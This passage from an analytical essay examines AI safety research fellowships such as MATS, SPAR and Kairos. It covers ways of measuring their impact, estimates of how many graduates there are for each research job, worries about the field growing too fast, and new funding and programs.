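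These are good reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but much weaker reasons not to randomize the last few places. In the earlier selection model, with 2,210 applicants and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and quality, the people ranked 101 to 120 are on average only 0.04 standard deviations better than those ranked 121 to 140. Filling the last 20 places by lottery from those 40 people would lower the average quality of the winners by 0.02 standard deviations. A lottery also needs far fewer people than a discontinuity design. Twenty winners and twenty losers in each cohort would produce two groups of 100 after five cohorts, and MATS now completes five cohorts in less than two years. Mentors would keep most of their control if those in each stream could name two applicants they rated about equally and let chance decide between them.

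Commenters disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One disliked the idea that the best applicant might miss a place by chance, though this couldn't happen if the lottery covered only borderline applicants. Another thought a lottery with clear rules could be fairer than a ranking that looks more precise than it is.

Kidd also said that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles in existing ones, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. This delay is a problem for a new experiment but not for a study of past applicants, since people who applied for the summer 2024 cohort have already had that much time.

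He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and suggested that its staff might be better at evaluating it than an independent evaluator who doesn't know the field. If so, there may be good evidence that outsiders can't see. But another commenter noted that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best grants available, which differs from measuring a program's effects. Kidd later said he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team but doubted whether anyone could hire one.

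Several other people objected that if a few fellows produce most of a program's impact, a study of borderline applicants leaves them out. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the program may make the biggest difference for borderline applicants.

Her answer depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose a fellowship place raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field by 20 points and an outstanding applicant's chance by three. If the outstanding person's work is worth five times as much, the borderline applicant's place adds a third more value. If it is worth twenty times as much, the outstanding applicant's place adds three times as much. But the strongest applicants get in whether the cohort is small or large, so the decision about cohort size depends on how often an outstanding person turns up among the borderline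 applicants. Such people are so rare that even a study of several hundred applicants would find only a handful.

### How many graduates there are for each job

Żurek writes that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. She doesn't explain how she arrived at this range or list the programs it covers. An announcement published the same spring, for a program that trains non-research staff, gives the same range for around 20 research fellowships, also without explanation. Both figures may well come from the same estimate.

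The range is plausible, but it probably overstates how many people are looking for full-time research jobs. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people in SPAR's latest round. If SPAR accepted about 300 in the previous round, its participants, who work part-time, could make up a third or more of the total.

Some people also appear in the total more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He found that 21.5% had done another fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterward. Only 6.9% of those from MATS had done another afterward, so MATS is more often the last fellowship a person does. If 11% of the 2026 graduates go on to another program, subtracting them leaves about 1,800 to 2,200 people.

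Clay also estimated that around 80% of the people in his dataset work in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of an AI safety job, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication. He listed the share who would have entered the field without a fellowship as an open question.

There is no comparable estimate of the number of jobs. Żurek found no good count of people working in the field more recent than 2023. The announcement for non-research staff puts the number of researchers at a few thousand. Suppose there are 3,000, organizations add 30% to their research staff in a year, and 10% of existing researchers leave. That would create 1,200 openings for about 2,000 graduates, before counting applicants who never did a fellowship. The growth and departure rates are guesses, but at the same departure rate, research staff would have to grow by more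 than 55% to provide a job for every graduate.

Interviews with employers also suggest that junior researchers outnumber the jobs open to them. In the late 2025 interviews by MATS, organizations said they had too few supervisors, so they hired only people who could work with little supervision. They expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Some large organizations could supervise more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

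In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage was no longer of researchers but of generalists, meaning people who run programs, organizations and operations. It cited employers' reports that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings attract zero to five out of hundreds. If these reports are accurate, f is low for junior research jobs and high for most others. But the reports are anecdotal, and Kairos was about to launch a program for generalists. The qualified applicants who were turned down may also have been less good at the job than the person hired.

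A grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy explained why AI safety organizations can struggle to fill jobs while turning many applicants away. Many capable people want to work in the field but lack training, contacts and knowledge of it, while organizations want people who can contribute immediately. A fellowship prepares people to do that, so its graduates may be filling jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, even with hundreds of applicants.

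The MATS interviews support part of this argument. Employers most trusted recommendations from someone they knew who had worked closely with the candidate, and fellowships produce such recommendations. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, better information about candidates can lead to better hires. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so they could see four or five times as many people.

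A larger cohort may weaken this benefit. Most employers could judge how much weight to give a mentor's praise when MATS had a handful of well-known mentors, but with 100 mentors, many recommendations come from people the employer has never met. MATS could offset this with a standard evaluation that compares each fellow with others, as some of the employers suggested.

Asking employers directly would give the best evidence about f. The auditor suggested asking each hiring manager who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the person they hired hadn't applied. She found only one organization that comes close to asking this, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It says that 15 of its headhunting placements involved a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering. Data on how long jobs stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help.

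Żurek concludes that more research training would still be useful if it brought in senior people or prepared people for jobs that employers can't fill. She had been in the field for four months when she published her review, and she warns that much of it relies on material from a few sources, including Kidd and MATS. The evidence for a shortage of supervisors is therefore less independent than it would seem from the number of documents.

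### The worry about growing too fast

These concerns predate the recent growth in fellowships. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. In May 2023, when its cohorts had about 60 fellows, MATS responded to criticisms that programs like its own produce more researchers than there are jobs, train people who end up making AI more powerful, and fill the field with naive or deferential opinions.

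MATS answered that its alumni were creating some jobs. Three had started organizations or teams that hired other researchers: Apollo Research, Leap Labs, and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MATS also expected public interest in AI to bring in more funders and employers. It counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to safety or gained skills that would help them get hired later.

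The prediction about funders and employers has held up well, and so has the point about founders, since about a tenth of MATS's older alumni have co-founded start-ups. But founders alone can't employ the rest of their cohort. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows start organizations in pairs, and another 65 want jobs in the field. To employ them all, each of the five new organizations would have to hire 13 of them and nobody from outside the cohort. Most of these hires would be junior, and a new organization has few people to supervise them.

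MATS addressed the risk that its program makes AI more powerful by arguing that most of its fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway. It estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical researchers working on AI capabilities, and thought it very unlikely that a cohort produced even one to five such capabilities researchers. Clay later estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his dataset, or roughly 30, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. By MATS's estimate, those 30 would cancel the work of three to six safety researchers.

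But if MATS discounts the harm from the 30 on the assumption that they would have entered machine learning anyway, it should also discount the benefit, because many of the safety researchers might have found safety jobs without a fellowship. The fair comparison is between the people a fellowship moves into safety work and the people it moves into capabilities work, and no program has measured either group.

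In his 2025 post, Kidd noted that after the 2022 memo, leading AI companies had doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Their growth shows that organizations can expand quickly and still function, but it is less helpful as a guide for the safety field. Bad hiring at a company shows up in its products and revenue, while in a research field it may go unnoticed for years.

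### New programs and new money

Since then, both fellowships and funding have grown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a paid program at OpenAI that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and Anthropic has expanded its fellowship to cover computer security, reinforcement learning and economics. Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS therefore have more alternatives than they did in 2023, which probably reduces d. The new programs also increase the number of graduates competing for the same jobs.

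Coefficient Giving has awarded Kairos $50 million over two years, the largest recent commitment. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had previously recommended a grant of $886,285 to Kairos. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says the number of strong applicants has also risen, but more slowly.

Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants, checked each result by hand, and found about 80 who got full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. It believes that a large fraction of them owe their jobs mainly to Kairos, partly because many hadn't been in any other program. But Kairos had no comparison group, and it doesn't say how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate a placement rate.

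Most of Kairos's plans for the money will increase the supply of people more than the number of research jobs. It is expanding its short workshops, its support for university groups, and SPAR. Two other plans address the shortages more directly. SPAR will hire research managers to help inexperienced mentors, and an incubator due to open in early 2027 will help people start new organizations.

Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who have agreed to be included. Kairos hopes programs will eventually use it to track their impact. If the database included rejected applicants and their scores, it could supply most of the data for a pooled discontinuity study.

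Kairos's staff grew from three in January to 12 when it announced the grant, and it aims to have 18 by the end of 2026. One reader warned that growing too quickly can make an organization impossible to steer, and said Kairos should be prepared to let people go.

Urgency doesn't increase the number of supervisors, but some people think the field should take in everyone it can, whatever the state of the job market. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, urges listeners worried about AI to change careers immediately, because AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If she is right, a fellow who starts a year sooner is worth far more than one who starts on time, but a ten-week program with a six-month extension would use up half or more of the time she thinks is left.

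Jobs also depend on funding that could shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt the field, since many of its donors work for those companies or have invested in them. One person he consulted cited an estimate from Anthropic's Claude model of a 10% chance of an 80% fall within two years, but would have guessed higher. Fellows who start in summer 2027 and complete a six-month extension will be looking for work in early 2028, so a program that sets its cohort size by today's funding is assuming that the funding will last until then.
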